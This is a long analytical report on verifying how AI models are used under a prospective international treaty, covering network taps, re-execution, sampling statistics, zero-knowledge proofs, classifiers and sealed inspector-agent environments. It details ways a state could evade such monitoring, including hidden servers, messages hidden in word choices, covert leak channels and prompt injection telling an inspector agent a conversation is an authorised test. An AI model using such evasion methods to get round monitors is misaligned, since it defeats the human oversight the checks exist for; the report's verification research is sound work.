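The number of bans rose almost eightfold in the last six months. That could reflect more misuse, a more sensitive detector, or a campaign against accounts in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The total includes bans for prohibited uses and for breaches of the terms of service and regional rules, and Anthropic doesn't break it down by reason. The page for early 2025 mentions only the usage policy, so the three rows may not count the same kinds of bans.

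Appeals give limited evidence about wrongful bans. The 42,000 bans overturned in early 2026 are probably a minimum count of wrongful bans, because the number of appeals was only about 3.5 per cent of the number of bans and some people with a good case won't have bothered to appeal. The higher success rate might mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, or that it reviewed appeals more generously. The table has no information about missed violations, because nobody appeals against them.

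For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data and 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. It gives no figure for bans or for the company's own referrals to the police. The number of child-safety reports is the easiest of all these figures to confirm, since the National Center receives the reports and could compare its count with OpenAI's.

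### What the law requires

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a record of use. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit, must build in automatic event logging, and the companies that control the logs must normally keep them for at least six months. The 2026 amendments postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

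These logs could help an authority establish what a declared system did. But whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on the purpose its provider declares. The list of high-risk systems includes those intended to influence elections, and the operator of a covert campaign has a strong reason not to declare that purpose.

For general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks, the Commission can instead demand documents from the developer and evaluate the model. It would learn about the company's procedures and the model's abilities. The AI Office's new power to order inspections might give it access to records of what users did, if the company has kept them.

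A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, does concern users' conduct. It requires Anthropic to publish data on moderation, enforcement and complaints for certain features of its Claude.ai service. Anthropic compiles these figures itself. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a combination of automatic detection and user reports.

California's SB 53 concerns developers of frontier models, the most capable ones. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., November 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that under the law these companies design their own risk-management practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies have the power to verify their claims. The claims concern risks and safeguards, so a customer's fraud would presumably come up only as part of a serious incident or as a test of a safeguard. The report also finds that California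 still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two further Californian laws, which deal with auditors. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone outside it from offering an audit. These laws cover who may audit and by what standard, but they do not give anyone access to users' conversations.

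Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year and to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. An auditor could check whether a company runs the misuse monitoring its framework describes. To judge whether the monitoring works, the auditor would also need a sample of conversations, including some that the software did not flag. Because the framework concerns catastrophic risks, the audit would probably not cover most fraud and influence campaigns.

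A narrow scope can make an audit nearly useless. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but apparently covered too little to change employers' behaviour much. An audit of AI companies' monitoring procedures could fail in a similar way. In June 2025, OpenAI had a detector, trained reviewers and a written threshold, and it followed its procedure.

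### Evaluators inside the company

Voluntary arrangements could go deeper than these laws, because a company can let an outsider see whatever it likes. The broadest so far is the accord that President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. All of these concern how a company governs itself. The accord has no legal force, so a company could narrow the auditor's access without breaking any law.

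Embedded evaluators may prove more useful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. An evaluator inside a company could read borderline cases, ask why reviewers dismissed them and attend a debate like the one about the Tumbler Ridge account. But the pledges were part of a proposal to control the pace of AI development, so the evaluators' main job may well be to examine new models before release. Whether they see customers' conversations will depend on the terms each company agrees with them.

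There is some evidence that outsiders with access find weaknesses in AI companies' monitoring. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's report, describes how an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal use of AI. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them. That system covers the company's own staff and agents, but a similar exercise on customer traffic would test a detector far better than reading a policy does.

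The same summary describes a failure that an evaluator could easily have missed. For eleven months, traffic from the outside contractors who rate Anthropic's models ran without the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests. The setting that switched the classifiers off also stopped the system from recording flags, so an evaluator who checked only the flag log would have found no violations in that traffic and could not have told from the log that the classifiers were off. Anthropic disclosed the gap, and a later search of the transcripts it had kept found no evidence of worrying misuse.

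## How could an inspector know that the record of use is complete and true?

An empty log can mean that nobody broke the rules or that nobody was recording. During the eleven-month gap at Anthropic, the log alone could not have shown which was true. Country B has the same problem when it checks country A's log, except that A may want the gap. Scher and Thiergart require that the overseer of a deployed model know of every running copy and that every known copy be under the agreed monitoring. If a single copy fails either requirement, it can do all the prohibited work while the records of the other copies show no violations.

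One approach that seems promising is to keep the weights inside a data centre under strong security and monitor it closely, so that inspectors guard a building instead of searching for copies. This approach relies on the weights being far larger than the model's answers. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers) fill about a terabyte at one byte each, while an answer of a few hundred words fills a few kilobytes. Anyone smuggling out the weights has to move several hundred million times as much data as the model sends in a reply. A speed limit on the outgoing line isn't enough by itself, because a terabyte gets out in a little over a day at ten megabytes a second. Inspectors also have to check that the outgoing data consists of answers.

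Guarding the building works best when the operator wants to keep the weights inside, as a company that fears thieves does. But country A owns its copy, and could have made a second one before B's inspectors arrived. Running the second copy wouldn't take much hardware. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) mentions a test in which eight NVIDIA H100 chips served a model with 400 billion parameters. Eight chips fit in a single server, and inspections of A's declared data centres would not find a server kept elsewhere, such as in a ministry basement.

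### Declared and undeclared uses

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two parts, one for declared uses of computing power, which the prover reports itself, and one for undeclared uses. They set two subgoals for each part. The table applies these subgoals to the influence campaign that B suspects.

| Subgoal | What B has to establish | How A could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | A's declared models and outputs came about as A claims | Run an unapproved model under an approved name |
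| 1B | The declared models, data and code have the required properties | Declare posts by invented citizens as public-health notices |
| 2A | A has accounted for all use of its known data centres | Run the campaign on servers it reports as idle |
| 2B | A has no hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips | Run the campaign on a copy that B has never heard of |

Only subgoal 1B concerns the campaign's purpose, and it requires someone or something to read the requests and answers. B still needs the other three subgoals to be met, because otherwise A can choose which requests and answers are available to read.

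One way to reach 2A is to account for computing time. In Scher and Thiergart's version, a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier checks the entries and works out whether enough chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. This suits a rule against large training runs, but the unexplained hours can still be enough for an enormous influence campaign. Suppose a data centre with 10,000 chips can explain 98 per cent of their time. The other 2 per cent equals 200 chips running around the clock, too few for a large training run. But if each chip can generate 1,000 tokens a second (an assumption, since real rates vary widely), those 200 chips produce about 17 billion tokens a day, or more than 200 million short posts.

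Subgoal 2B is harder still. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three are security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could circumvent all three of these technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on a list of open problems. The other three, which need little preparation, are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of intelligence agencies. How well whistleblowing works depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. A secret training run on thousands of chips probably needs many people, but a few trusted officials could run one server for the office that invents citizens. B probably can't rule that out, so its assurance extends mainly to the data centres it knows about.

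### One request through the taps

In Cankaya's design, the verifier monitors what leaves the known data centres, because A can't use a result in a campaign until it leaves the building. Inspectors enclose a group of servers, perhaps a few hundred AI chips, so that all communication with the outside passes through a network tap, a device that copies or fingerprints the traffic.

Suppose A's office asks the model to rewrite the paragraph about the closed bridge in the voice of a retired teacher. The request and the answer travel over the same line as remote logins, file transfers and other ministries' work. The tap computes a hash of each group of packets without separating these kinds of traffic. A hash is a short string that changes completely if one character of the data changes, and nobody can feasibly work back from it to the data. B receives only these hashes, which serve as commitments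 that fix A's record without revealing it.

A has to be sure that the tap sends B only the hashes. The tap therefore sends them over an optical fibre that splits in two, with one branch going to each party, and A compares its copy with hashes it has computed from the same traffic. A and B each record when a hash arrives. The tap doesn't send timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message.

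A stores the plain records and writes a manifest that lists which hashes belong to each request, answer or file. With the manifest, B can ask for a sample of conversations instead of an arbitrary slice of a file transfer. B doesn't have to trust A's labels, because checking a sampled record also exposes a false label.

Weeks or years later, B picks some hashes at random and demands the records behind them. A loads these records into a sealed environment inside its own data centre, where computers hash them again. If A has deleted one of them or changed a word in it, A fails the challenge. Altering records afterwards doesn't help A, because it committed to every record before it knew which ones B would pick. B can also re-examine old records with better software, so to hide anything from it, A would have to guess years in advance what that software will look for.

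A matching hash proves that these bytes crossed the line, but not that the approved model produced them. The computers therefore run the approved model again on the recorded request and compare the result with the recorded answer. This step, called re-execution, requires powerful chips that B may not trust. Cankaya's solution is to have a small, simple computer that B does trust keep the recorded answer and pass only the request to the powerful machine. Because the powerful machine never receives the recorded answer, it can match it only by doing the computation, even if it is corrupted. If the answers agree, the content of the request can go on to whatever method the two countries have chosen for judging it.

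The design is a working draft, though parts of it have precedents. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, for example, used 60 devices to tap, timestamp and capture traffic on its Frankfurt network, where European financial rules require timestamped evidence. Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors. Cankaya also raises the open question of how far an operator can explain all outgoing data by what came in. This matters a great deal for completeness because much of the traffic on such a line has nothing to do with answering requests, and undeclared answers could be hidden in any data that nobody can explain. Even the way a server splits data into packets varies from run to run, although Cankaya reports that custom networking software can make it repeatable.

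A could also try to bypass the tap by sending signals through radio waves, sound or the power line. Cankaya thinks keeping such leaks below kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them. At one kilobit a second, leaking the terabyte of weights would take about 250 years, but the same leak could carry about 43,000 posts of 250 characters a day. So a leak that is harmless under a rule about training could matter a lot under a rule about influence campaigns. A would still have to hide its transmitter from B's sensors throughout the campaign, and might well judge that too risky.

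Inspectors can also check whether a server has room for a hidden model by filling its memory with random numbers and then asking for some of them back under a tight time limit. The server can meet the limit only if it holds the numbers. Cankaya estimates that this takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their disks. In an early test by Amodo Design, an engineering firm, wiping one rack reportedly took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes of storage untouched. That is enough for a hundred copies of a trillion-parameter model, so for now this check adds little assurance about hidden copies.

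### Getting the same answer twice

Re-execution works only if the model gives the same answer to the same request, and often the answers don't match exactly. Chips round the result of each calculation, so the last digits of a sum depend on the order of the additions. That order can change with the number of requests the chip processes together. A tiny difference in those digits can make the model choose a different word, which then changes the rest of the answer.

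Without an exact match, an honest A would fail some checks, which would give a dishonest A an excuse for failing them. B could accept any answer that is close enough, but A could then hide a message in its choices between near-equal words. In one researcher's small test of a simplified check, these choices left room for about 0.3 bits of hidden data per token. At that rate, hiding one character takes roughly 27 tokens, so a long report on road repairs could carry a short secret note.

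Cankaya argues that operators can get an exact match without slowing their service if they avoid calculations whose order depends on chance and record five things. These are the type of chip, the exact weights, how the model is spread across chips, the software versions, and the number of requests in each batch. Only the number of requests changes while the model is running, and recording it takes one whole number per step. Another machine, even of a different make, can then repeat the arithmetic in the same order. Cankaya has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, which has about four billion parameters. The models that matter most to a treaty are far larger, and the demonstration software isn't built for speed.

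Operators can also use software that always performs the calculations in the same order. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, reportedly estimates that this slows computation by 5 per cent, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal slowdown. These are the companies' own estimates, but both reportedly use such software in real training runs, which they would have little reason to do if it were much slower. Repeatability is therefore probably not the main obstacle to re-execution.

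### How many records does B have to check?

B can't re-run everything that A's data centres do, so it relies on chance. Let *p* be the share of records that are illicit, and suppose for now that checking an illicit record always exposes it. One randomly chosen record is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability of catching at least one violation is therefore

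1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

To have a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one illicit record, B needs about 3/*p* samples, where *p* is the fraction of records that are illicit. If one record in 1,000 is illicit, B needs 3,000 samples, and if one in a million is, B needs about 3 million. As long as the sample is a small part of the whole, the total number of records doesn't matter, so 3,000 samples give the same chance with a billion records as with a million.

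The total matters when B cares about a fixed number of violations, because the same violations are a smaller share of a larger total. Cankaya imagines a fleet of 200,000 AI chips that handles about 17 billion requests a day. For that fleet, the formula gives the following:

| Illicit requests in a day | Share of all requests | Records to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
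| 17,000 | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 100 | 1 in 170 million | about 500 million |
| 1 | 1 in 17 billion | about 16 billion |

The chance of catching a single illicit request equals the share of records that B checks. Sampling is therefore almost useless against one conversation in which someone gets help with a pathogen, and even a successful check would come after the person had the answer. Sampling works better against a state programme, which has to keep making requests. Suppose A's campaign makes 100,000 requests a day and B checks 11,000 records a day. B's chance of sampling at least one of the campaign's requests is 6 per cent on the first day, but it rises to 86 per cent after a month and passes 95 per cent in the seventh week.

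These figures assume that every check works. Re-execution nearly meets that assumption for false records, since an answer that the approved model didn't produce should fail to match. For prohibited uses, the inspector has to recognise the purpose from the text, and if they recognise only half of these uses, B needs twice as many samples. If the inspector can't recognise the request about the retired teacher, no number of samples is enough.

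Disk failures will destroy some records, so if the agreement treated every missing record as a violation, an honest country would soon be in violation. But if the two countries tolerate the loss of one record in 10,000, A can discard the records it wants to hide, up to 1.7 million requests a day in Cankaya's fleet. A larger sample doesn't help, because it only confirms that A stayed within the limit. B could ask A to keep several copies in separate places, which would make accidental losses rare enough for a much stricter limit.

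B may not need a 95 per cent chance of catching A if A is a covert adversary, a concept Cankaya takes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Unlike an openly hostile attacker, which can keep trying, a covert adversary fails the first time anyone catches it. If a detection probability of just over 5 per cent deters A, as in the earlier example, and one record in a million is illicit, B needs only about 51,000 samples instead of 3 million.

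This saving depends on a government that fears exposure and can't explain away a failed match. A government that expects a war next month may not care what an audit finds next year. A failed match could also mean either that A cheated or that a cosmic ray flipped a bit in a chip's memory. Cankaya therefore proposes that the parties test the system beforehand to learn which faults happen by accident, and agree on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures to establish whether the cause was a technical error or malice. A could also rehearse its evasion in secret on a replica of the system, though it would still have to get past every layer of the real one each time.

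### Zero-knowledge proofs

Re-execution requires a place where A's plain records meet computers that B trusts, and A may not want such a place in its data centre. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for one. It lets the prover show that a computation had a certain result without revealing the private numbers that went into it. The verifier checks a relation of the form

*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*

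where *C* is the computation that the model performs, *x* the request, *y* the answer and *w* the private part, such as the weights. B would learn that A knows weights that turn this request into this answer, and that they are the weights A committed to earlier, but it wouldn't learn the weights themselves.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers at institutions including EPFL and MIT. With FlashProve, a provider commits to a model and then proves that the model produced each response. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help customers detect a substituted model and help check compliance with future rules on the pace of AI development.

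The researchers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for any one token. Help Net Security reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and that one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. One H100 chip proves about 110 tokens a second, and proving takes about 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this ratio compares proving with reading the prompt. Models usually write text more slowly than they read it, so the ratio to the total chip time for serving an answer is probably lower.

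Proving every request would take too much computation, but proving a random sample is practical. Cankaya bases an estimate on zkLLM, an older system that needs 803 seconds for one proof about a model with 13 billion parameters. If 100 of the fleet's 200,000 chips are set aside, they can produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If no proof fails that day, an inspector can be 95 per cent confident that at most 0.028 per cent of the records were false. With 17 billion requests, nearly 5 million records could still be false.

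At FlashProve's speed, the same number of chips could produce about 930,000 proofs a day for 1,024-token requests, which would lower the limit to roughly 55,000 false records. B could check all these proofs with about 230 processor threads, or ten ordinary servers, but would have to receive some 17 terabytes of proofs a day. This estimate is optimistic for longer conversations. *Sable* (2026), which presents a competing proof system, points out that FlashProve works at a length of 1,024 tokens, where attention (the step in which the model relates each token to the others) is only a small part of the computation.

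Proofs have become much faster to generate. *Sable* puts zkLLM's proving time at 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token, and FlashProve's at 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter and token, about 54 times less. Newer chips account for part of the difference.

A small experiment by one researcher gave a far worse figure, with proofs for tiny models taking more than a million times as long as computing a single output token. The test reproduced the chip's exact rounding, and a simplified version that used whole numbers ran about ten times faster. The researcher argued that even a millionfold slowdown is bearable if only a sample of tokens is proved. A data centre that uses 0.1 per cent of its computing power for proofs could prove one token in every billion, so a cheater could expect to produce about a billion false tokens before a check caught one. The researcher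 first estimated that a cheater could smuggle out a few gigabytes this way, but corrected the estimate to tens of terabytes in the comments, because each false step can also carry about 30 kilobytes of the model's intermediate results.

In the same discussion, a commenter relayed specialists' objection that the proof for one token must cover all the text before it, which would take some 10,000 times more computation in a long conversation. The researcher replied that A could commit to the intermediate results and prove one step at a time, but the two did not settle the point. Tens of terabytes may be tolerable under a rule against secret training, as the researcher thinks, but under a rule against influence campaigns, a billion tokens is enough for about 14 million short posts.

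FlashProve avoids the problem of exact rounding by proving a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. Ordinary services don't run that version. Ticong reports that, of 192 replies from the model as services normally run it, none matched the whole-number version's first choice at every token. A would therefore have to switch its services to the whole-number version, or B would have to accept a looser check that gives A some freedom over the words. *Sable* reproduces every rounding step of the computation it proves but, unlike FlashProve, doesn't yet hide anything. A and B would want one system that does both.

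A treaty would probably also need more secrecy than FlashProve was built for. A customer who checks a proof already has the request and the answer, but B isn't supposed to see A's text, so the proof would have to refer only to the hashes from the tap. A flaw in the code could also let A prove something false without anyone noticing. The researchers used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to show that the protocol is sound, but Help Net Security notes that they don't promise that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code all match.

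Commercial demand will probably help with some of this. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a workshop on AI verification, describes proving which version of a model is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Developers also want to know that nobody has tampered with their models. But neither they nor their customers need proof of what an answer was for, and FlashProve doesn't provide it. Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026) points out that the proof ties an answer to a model but doesn't show that the content is true. Country A could attach a valid proof to every post by an invented citizen.

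## How could the record be judged without being revealed?

Suppose country A's records are complete and the approved model produced every answer in them. Someone still has to decide whether any answer is evidence of a prohibited use. This takes judgement, as Cankaya acknowledges, whereas checking a model against the approved list is a mechanical comparison. Whoever judges has to see the text, but A will not let country B's officials read its ministries' conversations. Cankaya therefore requires that confidential data never leave the monitored building, even encrypted, and that B learn only what the two countries have agreed to disclose. In practice, this means software has to do most of the reading.

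### Classifiers that run beside the model

Scher and Thiergart propose that country B train a classifier to recognise prohibited uses and give it to country A in a form that A can run but can't easily study. A passes every request and answer through the classifier, which labels each one "permitted" or "not permitted". B receives only the labels, and A can check that the channel can't carry anything more. A committee with members from several countries then examines the records labelled "not permitted", on computers with no outside connection. B has to trust the committee and whatever evidence shows that A ran the classifier.

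Scher and Thiergart would hide both the classifier's workings and its labels from A, because A could otherwise rewrite a request until it passed. But if A can't see how the classifier works, B could train it to flag conversations about A's submarines. From one label per request, B could learn when such conversations took place, and perhaps where. The committee would eventually notice that many flagged records had nothing to do with the treaty, but B would already have the information by then.

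B could get around this problem by showing A a new classifier just before running it on A's old records, which A can no longer change because it handed over their hashes in advance. A could check that the classifier looks only for treaty violations, but it would be too late to reword anything. B would need a new classifier for each round, because A would know how to avoid the old one.

The harder problem is showing that every request went through the classifier. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside the data centre and fitting the chips with devices that let them process a batch of requests only after the classifier has checked it. A data centre that both countries trust could instead rerun the classifier on some of the requests and compare the labels. A zero-knowledge proof could also work in principle, since a classifier is usually a neural network too, and much smaller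 than the model it monitors. These methods would show that the classifier ran, but not that it recognises influence campaigns.

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of such classifiers as medium and expected them to take one to two years to develop. AI companies already run similar filters on their own traffic, so most of the remaining work is in keeping the records secret and proving the result. Scher and Thiergart put the cost at under 10 per cent of the cost of running the model. For the fleet of 200,000 chips in Cankaya's example from the previous section, that could mean the equivalent of almost 20,000 chips. Checking only a sample afterwards would cost much less, since a sample of 3 million records is under 0.02 per cent of that fleet's daily requests.

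### Inspector agents in a sealed environment

A classifier usually scores one text at a time. An inspector agent is a language model with access to other software, so it can read a whole conversation, look up earlier records from the same account and consider them together. Cankaya would run inspector agents inside A's data centre, in the sealed environment, which might be as small as three server racks.

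The environment contains at least three groups of computers. A trusts one of them, B trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. They come from different suppliers and share as little hardware and code as possible, so that a single flaw is unlikely to affect them all. A check goes through the following steps:

1. B sends the hashes it wants to check over an optical link that carries light in only one direction.
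2. A supplies the matching records, and every group of computers receives the same copy.
3. Each group checks the hashes, reruns the model and applies the inspection software.
4. The groups compare their verdicts, and no verdict leaves the environment unless they agree.
5. A's equipment converts the agreed verdict from light into an electrical signal and back again, which removes anything hidden in the light itself. It can also delay the verdict by a random amount, so that the timing carries no message.
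6. A and B each receive a copy.

If the record is clean, B might get back only the hashes it asked about. If it isn't, B might learn which hashes belong to the suspicious data. B has to trust its own computers and some simple optical parts, such as fibre splitters, which both countries can examine under a microscope.

Nuclear arms control offers a precedent. Cankaya describes CIVET, a system that analyses detector readings from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed. Both sides can inspect all of CIVET's hardware and software. But its task is much simpler than an inspector agent's, because it analyses a physical measurement and doesn't have to interpret what anyone meant.

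Judging meaning also makes it harder for the computers to agree. Honest computers always agree on whether a hash matches, but three different language models may well give different answers about a borderline conversation. In Cankaya's design, a disagreement blocks the result and starts an investigation, so borderline conversations could cause frequent investigations. If all three groups ran the same inspector model with repeatable arithmetic, their answers would match, but a trick that worked on one copy would work on all three. It would probably be better for each group to run several inspector models in turn and combine their answers by an agreed rule.

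A also writes part of what the inspector reads, so it could insert a sentence into its records telling the inspector that the conversation is an authorised test. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. Cankaya points out that inspectors need to resist such attacks and that Agentic Witnessing, an existing method for AI inspection, lists them as a risk. In this method, an AI auditor reads private files and may answer a question only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer therefore reveals at most two bits about the files, although a long series of questions could reveal much more.

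There is little evidence so far that an inspector agent can recognise a prohibited purpose. Hausenloy and Li built one from Anthropic's Claude. It gives a verdict, a level of confidence and the signals it relied on. According to Cankaya, in their demonstration the agent distinguished training from inference and classified models by size, using readings such as power and temperature. Those readings contain almost no information about purpose. Cankaya leaves open whether inspector agents will become harder to fool as AI improves, since the models they check will improve too.

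Scher and Thiergart expected that AI systems able to work on secret data and release only a harmless result would take one to four years to develop. They warned that a system capable of the task might still not be trustworthy. The sealed environment exists only as a design, although some of its parts resemble existing equipment.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment needs much less equipment, because it does the same job in a protected part of a single chip. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. When the inspection software starts, the chip computes a hash of the code and signs it with the key, and B checks the signature to learn which program is running. A then sends in its encrypted records. The program reads them inside the protected area, and only the signed verdict comes out. The same chip can therefore keep B's classifier secret from A and A's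 records secret from B.

This is the most mature way to run a private inspection, since NVIDIA already sells AI chips with a version of it, called Confidential Computing. But B has to trust the manufacturer and everyone who could obtain a key. If A extracted the key from one chip, it could sign a false statement that the inspection software had run and found nothing. A owns the chips and can study them in a laboratory for as long as it likes, and researchers keep finding ways to break this kind of protection. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing AI chips were secure enough against the most capable states.

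A might not need to break anything if the manufacturer is one of its own companies. China, for example, could reasonably worry that an American manufacturer would give its keys to an American data centre. Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to trust commercial suppliers to resist pressure from foreign governments, let alone from the suppliers' own. Inspecting the chip might not help. Researchers have hidden a malicious function in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya adds that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

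Scher and Thiergart describe a stronger version called FlexHEG, which encloses the AI chip and a separate secure processor in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one form of it in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. A researcher who reviewed these proposals in 2026 found that little had happened since the original paper.

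Trusted execution environments look more useful between a developer and its customer than between rival states. A developer may want evidence that a hospital runs the developer's model with the agreed misuse filter, and a hospital is unlikely to take a chip apart to forge that evidence. For rival states, Cankaya would reuse the software from Agentic Witnessing, which relies on trusted execution environments, and run it on the three groups of computers.

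### Reports that leave out small groups

B could also ask for a summary of what A's models do overall, instead of a verdict on each record. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to summarise how people use Claude. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes its main steps. A language model notes what each user asked for and leaves out personal details. Software then groups similar requests, and a model summarises each group. Clio drops groups with too few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations. Finally, another model grades each summary's privacy from 1 (it contains direct identifiers such as names) to 5 (it contains only general details).

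Anthropic's staff see only Clio's high-level summaries. Cankaya says these can expose coordinated misuse, but Anthropic has deliberately not connected them to automatic enforcement. Clio is a working tool, but Anthropic built it to study its own service. B would also need evidence that the tool had processed all of A's records, so A would have to run it in a sealed environment or a trusted execution environment.

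The minimum group size makes the reports much better at showing common uses than rare ones. Suppose the tool summarises a random million of the 17 billion requests that Cankaya's fleet handles in a day. A use that accounts for 1 per cent of requests appears about 10,000 times and gets its own summary. An influence campaign that makes 100,000 requests a day appears about

1,000,000 × 100,000 / 17,000,000,000 ≈ 6 times

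and the tool drops it. The sample would have to exceed 8 million requests before the campaign averaged 50, even if all its requests fell into one group. They might not, because A could have its invented citizens write about roads, schools and hospitals, so that their posts join large groups of harmless requests on the same subjects. A single conversation about a pathogen would never form a group of its own.

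*Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced the tool, acknowledges that personal information could still get through several of these protections, especially if they fail for related reasons. Related failures seem plausible, because language models both remove the private details and check the result. The paper also warns that a summary could reveal something sensitive about a whole community without identifying anyone in it. The researchers considered this unlikely after their privacy tests, and they audit the protections regularly.

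*CLIOPATRA*, a later paper, describes attempts to extract private information from the summaries that tools like Clio produce. A minimum group size is a weak defence if an outsider can add conversations. If the minimum is 50, an attacker could send 49 requests similar to a target's, and the summary would then describe a group with only one genuine member. If the tool also requires a minimum number of users, the attacker needs more accounts.

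Differential privacy gives a guarantee that does not depend on guessing what an attacker might do. It requires random noise in the process that produces the report, so that adding or removing one conversation barely changes the probability of any possible result. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of records that differ in one conversation, *M* the process, and *S* any set of possible reports. In its basic form the requirement is

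Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

where a smaller ε means more privacy. *Urania* (2025) presents what its authors call the first method for summarising chatbot conversations with a guarantee of this kind. It outputs only keywords that several conversations share. The researchers worked with public collections of real conversations and ran privacy tests similar to attacks that try to work out whether a particular record was in the data.

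The same guarantee limits what B can learn about a small violation. If A breaks the rule in *k* conversations, the factor *e*^ε becomes *e*^(*k*ε). If ε is 0.1 and the report for an innocent A would look suspicious once in 1,000 times, ten prohibited conversations raise that probability to at most 0.001 × *e*, or about 0.27 per cent, however B analyses the report. With 100 prohibited conversations the factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee no longer prevents detection. Differential privacy could therefore protect individual users and still allow B to detect a large campaign, if the campaign forms a group that is recognisable by more than a shared keyword such as "bridge" or "teacher".

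B could use these reports to decide where to look. If a report showed that A's agriculture ministry was producing thousands of first-person posts about local elections, B could concentrate its next sample there.

### A slow leak can carry a conversation

The sealed environment puts A's plain text inside computers that B supplied, so A has to assume that they will try to send some of it home. At 1,000 bits a second, the limit suggested for such leaks in the previous section, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take about 250 years to get out. A prompt of 6,000 bytes, roughly two pages of text, takes

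6,000 × 8 / 1,000 = 48 seconds.

A limit that protects the weights therefore does not protect conversations. The table also shows a limit a thousand times stricter.

| What leaks | At 1,000 bits a second | At 1 bit a second |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 250 years | 250,000 years |
| A 6,000-byte prompt | 48 seconds | 13 hours |
| A 256-bit encryption key | a quarter of a second | 4 minutes |
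| The answer to one yes-or-no question | a thousandth of a second | 1 second |

At the looser limit, B could collect 1,800 such prompts a day. To make B spend a year collecting one prompt, A would have to limit the leak to about one bit every 11 minutes. Cankaya thinks even a few bits could matter, because B controls programmable machines that handle weights, customer data and training data. B could learn from a single bit whether a record mentions a planned operation.

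A few racks are at least easier to guard than a whole data centre. But if every data centre has its own sealed environment, A has many places to guard, and a leak from any of them could be serious. A could instead send the records to a few shared environments, which would mean letting encrypted data leave its buildings. Cankaya leaves this choice open.

B's computers could also send a message by deliberately giving a wrong verdict. The groups would then disagree, and B would see that the result is missing. Cankaya counts this as one bit per fault and wants the countries to agree on how many faults they will tolerate. The true figure may be higher, because if B can see which of 3 million checks failed, each fault could carry about 21 bits, and a dozen or so could reveal an encryption key. Reporting only the number of faults in a large batch would close most of this channel, but the countries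 would still need a way to investigate the failed checks.

### Three thousand false alarms

Even an environment that leaked nothing would produce wrong verdicts. Suppose B samples 3 million records a day, the number that gave it a 95 per cent chance of drawing a use that makes up one record in a million. On average, three of the records are prohibited. If the inspector catches all three and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest, B receives

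2,999,997 × 0.001 ≈ 3,000 false alarms

and only about one alarm in 1,000 is genuine. This is the problem of rare violations described earlier, but the consequences are more serious between states. A company that wrongly bans a user can restore the account. B would be accusing another government of breaking a treaty, and Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence. If people had to read every flagged conversation, they would also read more than a million innocent ones a year.

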